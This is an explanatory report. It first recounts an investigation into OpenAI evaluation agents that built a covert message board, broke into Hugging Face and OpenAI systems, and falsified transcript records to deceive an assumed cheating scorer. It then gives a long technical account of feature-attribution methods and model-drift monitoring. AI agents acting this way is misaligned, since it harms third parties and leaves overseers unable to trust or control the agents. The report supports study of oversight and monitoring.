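In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. The agents' environments were supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They appear to have been looking for clues about how the test was scored. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

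OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July. OpenAI's systems had been recording transcripts throughout, so for a week it had detailed records of the attack without knowing that its agents had carried it out.

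Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, along with an export of the agents' message board.

How much the investigators could conclude depended heavily on how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI simply searched for any agent that had used the main board, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. The additional transcripts changed the account substantially. For example, the investigators learned only then that some tool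 records were false.

They estimated what was still missing from the transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the message board for 7–13 July and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They found the action for 93, and for another six they identified only the likely agent. They concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that most of the rest was lost when runs restarted or a transcript ended early. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points. The board may also be an imperfect measure of what is missing, because the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, though apparently not often.

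Any auditor who has two records of the same events can usefully compare them. A second record from different software often reveals omissions that a hash chain cannot.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Each had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the actual time, such as in the output of a command, and estimated the times of the actions in between. When they hid known times and predicted them, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are good enough to establish which day an agent joined the attack, but they may not show which of two agents acted first.

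More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. As far as the investigators could find, all of these were small and obvious tests. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, which gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, but neither report reconciles them. Hashing the stored transcripts would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when the system saved them.

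OpenAI exported the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the service that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. Anchoring might have settled the question. If OpenAI had given an outside party a hash of the board each day, anyone could have checked whether the messages from the week of the attack had changed since.

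### Using AI agents to read the record

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 50 hours for one million tokens, so three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, or even in a year. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, traced messages to their authors, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

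One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators describe this as a serious limitation. They did not notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect that others remain. They also had to know what to ask for. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records, and a later search designed to find them still missed several cases.

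GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were also slanted, often adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer might have reduced this risk, although that model could have made just as many ordinary mistakes. The investigators still think the AI readers were worth using, because otherwise they could have examined only a tiny fraction of the evidence. Their account of the main events, such as the growth of the board and the shift towards attacking Hugging Face, seems fairly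 reliable because thousands of messages support it. Their descriptions of individual agents' motives are less reliable, partly because they often rest on summaries and partly because an agent's written reasoning may not match its actual reasoning.

The terms of the investigation imposed further limits. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not run the research model themselves or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment beyond the credit. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction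 decisions, but they stand by their findings.

### The warnings in May and June

According to OpenAI's own report on the earlier period, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and other instances of agents accessing the internet without permission. The activity continued into June.

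On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI's report gives no reason why.

The service failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it had identified, and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate that the board existed or why the communication between agents mattered. The responders on 27 June had already identified the board. By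 the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new one on the rebuilt service.

The monitoring produced warnings, and people looked at them. The runs continued because the on-call staff judged the June alert tolerable, and because what they learned apparently did not reach the people with authority to act. A more complete log would not have fixed either problem. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

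OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its training and evaluation runs. It claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company appears to have verified this, and Wijk and colleagues' terms of reference excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. An attack is also easier to detect in old transcripts once one knows what it looked like.

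Even if the claim is right, an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the runs, and nobody did on 27 June. A new rule on responses may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Monitoring tools must also remain out of reach of the agents they monitor. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. That does not mean they tampered with the tool.

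## What a feature attribution says about a model

The explanation given to the refused applicant listed her income as contributing -0.4 to her score. Several procedures can produce such a number, and its meaning depends on which one the lender's module uses.

### One model, several descriptions

Suppose the lender's score is a sum of terms, one for each field on the form, and each extra £600 of yearly income adds 0.1. The applicant earns £2,400 less than the average applicant. Her score is 1.0, and she needed 1.5.

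A gradient method reports the slope, which is 0.1 for each £600 of income. A Shapley value compares the applicant's income with the average applicant's and multiplies the £2,400 shortfall by the slope, which gives -0.4. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision: "With £3,000 more income, you would have been accepted."

All of these are true of the same model, but they are not equally useful to the applicant. If she reads -0.4 as the amount that held her back, she may think an average income would have got her the loan, but it would have raised her score only to 1.4.

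A neural network or a large set of decision trees is much more complicated than this sum, so attribution takes a more elaborate procedure. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one input. It creates hundreds or thousands of variants of the application by altering its fields, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the variants closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear model, the local surrogate, to the weighted results and reports the surrogate's coefficients. Someone has to choose how to alter the fields and how quickly the weight falls with distance. The surrogate follows the model's broad trend if the weight falls slowly and local bumps if it falls quickly, so a field's coefficient can change sign depending on this choice.

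Gradient methods suit models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. On a decision tree the slope is zero almost everywhere, because the score changes only in jumps. The slope at a single point can also mislead. If a network's score stops rising at £50,000, an applicant on £60,000 has a slope of zero for income, although her income earned her a lot of points. SmoothGrad averages the slope over copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input, x', and averages the slope along the straight line from there to the actual input, x:

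```
IG_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) × ∫ ∂f(x' + a(x - x'))/∂x_j da,   a from 0 to 1
```

The feature attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input x and its output at the baseline x'. They therefore depend on the baseline, so attributions computed against an imaginary applicant with no income will differ from those computed against one with an average income.

In its strict form, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that reverses the decision. This requires a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide how many months at an address count for as much as £1,000 of income. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that practical algorithms only search for a nearby input with a different outcome, which may not be the closest one. The lender might then tell the applicant that she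 needed £3,000 more income when a few more months at her address would also have been enough.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. SHAP, a widely used software package, treats the model's features as the players and its output as the winnings. The credit for feature j is:

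```
φ_j = Σ_S  [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) - v(S) ]
```

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. If the features are revealed one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The credit for j is therefore the average change in the expected output when j is revealed, taken over all orders.

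The credits add up to the model's output minus its average output. If the lender's average score is 1.7 and the applicant's is 1.0, her two credits of -0.4 and -0.3 account for the whole difference, and the credits for the other fields add up to zero. For a form with 20 fields, the sum for each feature covers more than 500,000 sets S, so the software usually estimates it from a sample.

The formula does not specify how to work out v(S), and the two standard conventions can give very different answers.

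### Two identical features

For example, a model might have two features, x1 and x2, and follow the rule f = x1. It ignores x2, which is a perfect copy of x1. For the input being explained, both features equal 1, and the average of each is 0.

Without either feature, the expected output is 0. With x1 alone, or with both, it is 1. The conventions give different expected outputs for x2 alone. The interventional convention sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from its usual range of values, as if the two were unrelated, so the expected output is 0. The conditional convention averages only over cases in which x2 is 1. In those cases x1 is also 1, so the expected output is 1.

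| Convention | v(neither) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Credits (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

There are two orders, each with a weight of one half. Under the interventional convention, x2 adds nothing in either order. Under the conditional convention, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an attribution of one half.

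Conditional attribution can credit x2 even when it is an imperfect copy of x1. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with the same rule, in which both features are 0 or 1 and x2 sometimes differs from x1. If the features match 90% of the time, an input where both equal 1 gets conditional credits of 0.3 for x1 and 0.2 for x2, while the interventional credit for x2 is still zero. The paper describes the conditional result as misleading.

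Whether a feature attribution misleads depends on the question being asked. The interventional credits show which fields affect the model's output when changed on their own, which is what an engineer looking for a faulty field wants to know. The conditional credits show how much each field reveals about the output, given how the fields vary together among real applicants. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) names these two aims in its title and argues that neither convention is right in general.

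To compute the interventional credits, the software runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as x1 = -1 with x2 = 1, where the model's behaviour may be erratic. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "out-of-distribution" problem. The conditional convention avoids it but requires a second model of how the features relate to one another. It can also credit a feature that has no effect on the output. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a model that relies on a stand-in for a sensitive characteristic, while others consider it a paradox.

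In the loan case, a conditional calculation could explain why the module attributed an effect of the applicant's phone to her income. Because the two are correlated, the calculation would attribute part of the phone's effect to income even if the model didn't use income.

The applicant can't tell from "Income: -0.4" which convention the module used. Both conventions produce one number per field, and both sets of numbers add up to the same total. The same software can compute either, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) did with SHAP's explainer for linear models. Günther and colleagues say that people mainly use the interventional version because it is easier to estimate, so the applicant could reasonably guess that the module used it. She would still not know the reference group, and her income might have counted in her favour if she was compared with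 other refused applicants.

### The randomisation tests of 2018

Researchers rarely know the correct attributions for a complex model, so they test attribution methods indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network's classification. They checked whether the highlighted parts changed when the network did.

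One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until the whole network was random. The other shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. That network had learned no real relation between images and labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. If a method describes what a network has learned, its maps should look very different after either change.

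Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, failed. In the first test, its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

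Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but only if they kept the signs of the values. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for an explanation of a working classifier.

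*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the weight-randomisation results depend on the images. The paper uses tasks in which each picture contains several objects but only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a trained network looked different from those for a random one. It may therefore have failed the original test partly because the pictures contained little to highlight except the main object.

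Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a method is accurate. It shows that the method responds to changes in the model, but the method could still give the wrong numbers.

### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people apply several explanation methods to the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanations disagree. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

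The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. These included German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, with seven for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. Because the methods use different scales, the researchers mostly compared which features each method ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features to rank. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, the correlation between rankings was 0.90 for LIME and SHAP but 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

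Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. In the tests on COMPAS, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures slopes and the second measures contributions. In the loan model, a field can have a steep slope and still contribute nothing if the applicant's value is average. So a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one method is wrong, but a user who wants "the most important feature" has to define "important."

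Few users seem to settle the matter this way. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, often because of its theory or its reputation for this kind of data. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which are only 12 of 14 people, so it is only a rough guide.

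*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, and after such training their agreement would be weaker evidence that either is right.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (PNAS, 2024). The theorem applies to methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear, roughly, if it gives each feature the credit for its own term whenever the output is a sum of separate terms. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are the main examples. The conditional credits of 0.5 and 0.5 are not linear, since x2 has no term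 of its own, so the theorem seems to cover SHAP only under the interventional convention. It does not cover LIME or plain gradients because their numbers need not add up to that difference.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include ones whose slope can change in many places. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, neural networks easily meet this condition.

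Suppose the module compares the applicant with a single reference applicant who earns £2,400 more, and that the score is still a sum of separate terms. In model A, the score rises steadily with income, by 0.1 for each £600. In model B, it falls by 0.1 over the first £600 above her income, then climbs by 0.5 to reach the same level as model A at the reference income. The two models give her the same score, and a complete and linear method gives her income a credit of -0.4 in both. An extra £600 of income would have raised her score under model A and lowered it under model B, but she cannot tell from the credit which model she faces.

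"No better than random guessing" refers to inferences like this one. It does not mean that the attribution is random or that the model predicts poorly. Someone who ignores the attributions and guesses yes to the question about £600 in 70% of cases will say yes in 70% of the cases where that is right and 70% of the cases where it is wrong. By the theorem, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee, across the whole class of models, that someone says yes more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

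This result describes the worst case. If the lender knows that its score always rises with income, model B is impossible, and a negative credit for income does show that the applicant would have scored higher with the reference income. The theorem applies when the reader knows little about the model's shape, as is usually true of applicants and sometimes of auditors.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether £600 more would have helped, the lender can add £600 to her income, leave the other fields unchanged and run the model again. To find out whether any raise of up to £3,000 would have reversed the refusal, it has to try many amounts in that range, and more of them if the score might change abruptly. This takes more computing than reading one number, and an auditor needs access to the version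 of the model that made the decision, but the answer does not depend on a convention for dividing credit among features.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Günther and colleagues extended the negative results to other kinds of explanation. They start with every model that the reader thinks the lender might have built and that would give the applicant a score of 1.0, then keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, where complexity means how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

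By this test, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. For example, if a graph of the model's output against income is a straight line with tiny, steep ripples on it, the gradient at the applicant's exact income depends on her position on a ripple, and the slope of the underlying line can't be inferred from it.

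The paper also finds that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees and that gradients are informative for functions with limited slope and curvature. The developer can also make an explanation informative by certifying that it holds throughout a region around the input, which rules out the ripples.

Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that current explanations of single decisions are meaningless without such assurances. They test whether an explanation narrows down what the model as a whole could be, but an applicant may care only about her own case. She would learn almost nothing about how the lender treats other people from "With £3,000 more income, you would have been accepted", but if it is true, it answers a question she is likely to have.

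*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If features x1 and x2 are identical, a model that uses only x1 makes the same predictions as one that uses only x2, so retraining could produce either. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, so it is unstable. Ranking them as tied is stable but leaves the pair unordered. The proof has been checked with Lean, software that verifies mathematical arguments, which makes a logical error unlikely but cannot show that the assumptions fit a particular lender's models.

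*Signal or noise?* provides some evidence of this instability in practice. The researchers trained neural networks to classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, using the same data each time and changing only the random seed. All of the networks performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52.

This later work does not overturn the 2024 theorem, but it suggests that attributions are more reliable when the developer restricts the model or gives assurances about its shape, and when users know what the numbers measure. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Some applied researchers are also becoming more careful. *Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution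 for circRNA modification profiling*, a biology paper, cites the impossibility results as a reason to validate findings by means other than SHAP scores.

### From the model to the world

If the lender states its conventions, the applicant's explanation can support the claim that her income lowered her score by 0.4 in version 4.2 of the model, compared with the average applicant and under the interventional convention. An engineer can check this claim about the model's sensitivity to one input.

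A feature attribution does not show that a loan refusal was correct, since SHAP would compute each feature's contribution the same way for a model that predicted repayment badly.

It also doesn't show that income affects repayment. A feature can receive a large credit even if it has no connection with the outcome, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Suppose repayment depends on regular pay, but the form asks only for total income and any bonus included in it. A good model would subtract the bonus from the total. An applicant with a large bonus would then see a negative number beside "bonus" and might conclude that the lender considers people with bonuses a bad risk, although bonuses have nothing to do with repayment in this example.

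The same problem affects advice based on counterfactuals. If this applicant had never received the bonus, her total income would have been lower by the same amount and her score would not have changed. But if she had just left the bonus field blank, her score would have risen, and she might have got the loan without being any more likely to repay it.

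## Finding performance failures with logs and attributions

One refused loan is weak evidence about whether a model works. To find out whether version 4.2 of its model has begun to misjudge applicants, the lender must compare many log entries from different periods. For some failures, it must also wait until borrowers repay or default.

### The monitoring loop

The lender first chooses a reference window, a period when it believes the model worked well, such as the first six months after launch. Software compares this with a live window, such as the past month, by computing a test statistic that measures how much the two differ. If the statistic passes a threshold, the software raises an alert and someone looks for the cause.

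The statistic can describe the inputs, the scores, the attributions or the model's errors. The first three are available as soon as an application arrives, but the lender can't compute the errors until it knows who repaid. If it defines default as three missed payments within a year, it will not know until next March how well it scored this March's borrowers, and it will never know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It also needs a case number to match each score with a repayment record.

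Monitoring is mostly a search for drift, a change after deployment in either the inputs a model receives or the relation between inputs and true outcomes. A lender's inputs change, for example, if a new advertisement attracts poorer applicants. Rising rents can change the relation by making people with the same income and debts more likely to default than before.

### The population stability index

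Lenders often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The software divides an input into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band:

```
PSI = Σ_i (q_i - p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)
```

Here p_i is the share in band i in the reference window, and q_i is the share in the live window. Suppose the lender's applicants have become poorer:

| Yearly income | Reference share, p | Live share, q | (q - p) × ln(q / p) |
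|---|---|---|---|
| Under £20,000 | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| £20,000 to £35,000 | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| £35,000 to £50,000 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Over £50,000 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.139 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term in the PSI can be negative, and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth checking, and anything higher indicates a major shift.

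The lender would therefore investigate a PSI of 0.139, which could have different causes. The advertisement may have worked, or a software update may have started recording some people's monthly pay as their yearly income. The PSI also doesn't show that the model's predictions have become worse, since the model may be just as accurate for poorer applicants.

Small samples also produce false alarms. With ten equally full bands and 100 applicants in the live window, the PSI will exceed 0.1 roughly a third of the time even if nothing has changed. With 1,000 applicants, this will almost never happen.

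### What no monitor can detect without outcomes

Suppose that this year's borrowers have the same incomes, debts and addresses as last year's, but living costs have risen and 12% of them will default instead of the 5% the lender expected. The model gives the same scores as before, and the population stability index (PSI) stays near zero for every field.

A more elaborate monitor would not help. Call the model f and the inputs in the live window X_1 to X_n. A monitor that has no outcomes can only compute something of the form:

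```
T = t(f, X_1, ..., X_n)
```

The lender can make the function t as complicated as it likes, using the scores, thousands of attributions, a second model trained to spot differences, or random sampling. But t does not use the outcomes, so the distribution of T depends only on t, f and the joint distribution of the inputs. If these are the same before and after defaults rise, the distribution of T is the same too, and so is the chance that T passes the alert threshold. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary months will also raise an alert in 1% of the months when defaults are at 12%.

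The argument applies to attributions because a Shapley value is computed from the model, the applicant's inputs and a reference group. An applicant whose income contributed -0.4 last year would get the same attribution this year, even though the score now implies a much greater risk.

The proof assumes that the inputs do not change, which is rare in a real downturn. More people may apply for loans, and with larger debts, which would trigger an alert from an input monitor. But the size of the alert would reflect the change in debts, so the lender could not tell from it how far the default rate had risen among similar people. The lender can also use information from outside the model. Unemployment figures might give it a reason to worry, and a missed first payment is an early but partial sign of whether a loan will default.

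The rise in defaults is easy to see once the outcomes arrive. Among 200 borrowers, a default rate of 5% produces about ten defaults, give or take three, while a rate of 12% produces about 24. The problem is that the lender has to wait a year for those outcomes and keeps lending in the meantime.

### Attributing the model's errors

Engineers can see from outcomes that a model has become worse without knowing why, and attributions can help them find the cause. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) applies Shapley values to a model's error instead of its output. Each feature then gets a number for how much it raised or lowered the error, and engineers can plot these numbers over time.

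A test of this approach used hospital records of 147,000 procedures. The model used 2,185 features to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, which a hospital needs to know for scheduling. Its training data came from the first year of records, and the next three years served as a simulated deployment.

To imitate a common kind of software fault, the researchers made rooms 6 and 13 trade labels in the last third of the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly when it began.

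They also found two problems that nobody had planted. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the error attributed to the general anaesthesia feature spiked briefly, and the researchers traced this to a temporary fault in how the hospital had configured its electronic records. The second problem was with a feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which reduced the error at first but became less useful over the years and eventually made the predictions worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long it took to treat the condition with ablation, in which doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue.

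In the atrial fibrillation case, the relation between an input and the outcome changed, so a monitor using only the inputs could not have been sure of detecting the problem. Lundberg and colleagues could detect it because they had the true duration of every procedure. A hospital knows a procedure's duration within hours, so it could run the same monitor in near real time, whereas a lender would have to wait a year for the outcomes it needs to produce the plots.

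The study is a demonstration on old data, and the researchers knew where to look for the swapped rooms. Hospital staff would have 2,185 plots to watch, and some would jump by chance.

### Explanation shift

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses attributions to monitor a model when no outcomes are available. The software computes SHAP values for a set of reference cases and for the new cases, then trains a second model, the detector, to predict from a case's SHAP values which set it came from.

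They measure the detector's success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen new case higher than a randomly chosen reference case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the AUC stays near 0.5, the model is using its features as before. If it rises, the detector's coefficients indicate which features' contributions have changed.

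In one experiment on artificial data, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 cases in each set, a standard statistical test on the separate features detected no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values detected a change, with p-values below 10^-147.

Another experiment shifted a feature that did not affect the outcome. The input test raised an alert, but the predictions and SHAP values did not change, so a monitor based on attributions would have avoided the false alarm.

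In a third test, the model added two features. The first originally ranged from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and the researchers swapped the ranges. The distribution of predictions stayed the same, but the distribution of SHAP values changed. Something similar would happen to the lender if new applicants had higher incomes but shorter stays at their addresses, and the two effects cancelled out in the score.

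SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so whenever the distribution of predictions shifts, the distribution of SHAP values must shift too. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) restates this result and uses the swapped ranges to show that the distribution of SHAP values can also shift when the distribution of predictions does not. Monitoring attributions can therefore reveal changes that monitoring predictions would miss.

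Attributions have a smaller advantage over monitoring inputs. With the model fixed, SHAP values can shift only if the inputs do, so a sufficiently good test on all the inputs together could detect the same changes. In Mougan and colleagues' comparison, a detector trained on the raw inputs also found the change in correlation, but it reacted to the irrelevant feature as well. Attributions are useful here mainly for filtering out drift in inputs the model hardly uses and for giving an engineer a list of features to examine.

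Mougan and colleagues also tested the detector on US census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The detector found the smallest difference for California and the largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This shows that the model was using its features differently in Puerto Rico, but the detector had no outcome data, so it could not show whether the predictions there were worse. They say that their method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes or predict a loss of accuracy.

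### Cues that nobody suspects

Comparing two time periods will not reveal a fault the model had from the start. One such fault is reliance on a spurious cue, an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no real connection with it. For example, a model that reads X-rays may learn to recognise a hospital's printed tag instead of a disease, because the hospital that uses the tag treats the sickest patients.

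Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal such a cue to someone who did not suspect it. They used sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images in each set, such as the hands of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. The normal models they used for comparison assigned fewer than 10% of such images to that class.

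When the researchers knew about the tag and examined tagged images, attributions usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each attribution map with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an analyst who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

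The evidence on unknown cues is harder to interpret. The researchers compared the maps that a faulty model and a normal model produced for the same untagged X-rays of hands. With three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But in practice an analyst has no normal model to compare with the faulty one, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale.

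The 2022 study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, either with one of three kinds of explanation or without any. The researchers warned only some of them that the model might rely on a spurious cue.

| Explanation shown for the faulty model | Median rating, not warned | Median rating, warned |
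|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but the median rating of 3 is neutral, and a neutral reviewer might well let the model through. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV results clearly rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user defines in advance, so the user must think of the stripes before testing for them.

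### Chest X-rays and outside data

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a network could use any consistent difference between the sources to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes networks trained on COVID-positive images from a public collection of 408 X-rays, largely copied from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from a single US hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the original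 sources, even though all of their training images came from one region.

The outside data revealed a failure but not its cause. The researchers ruled out some explanations by experiment. Simpler networks did no better, and the performance gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

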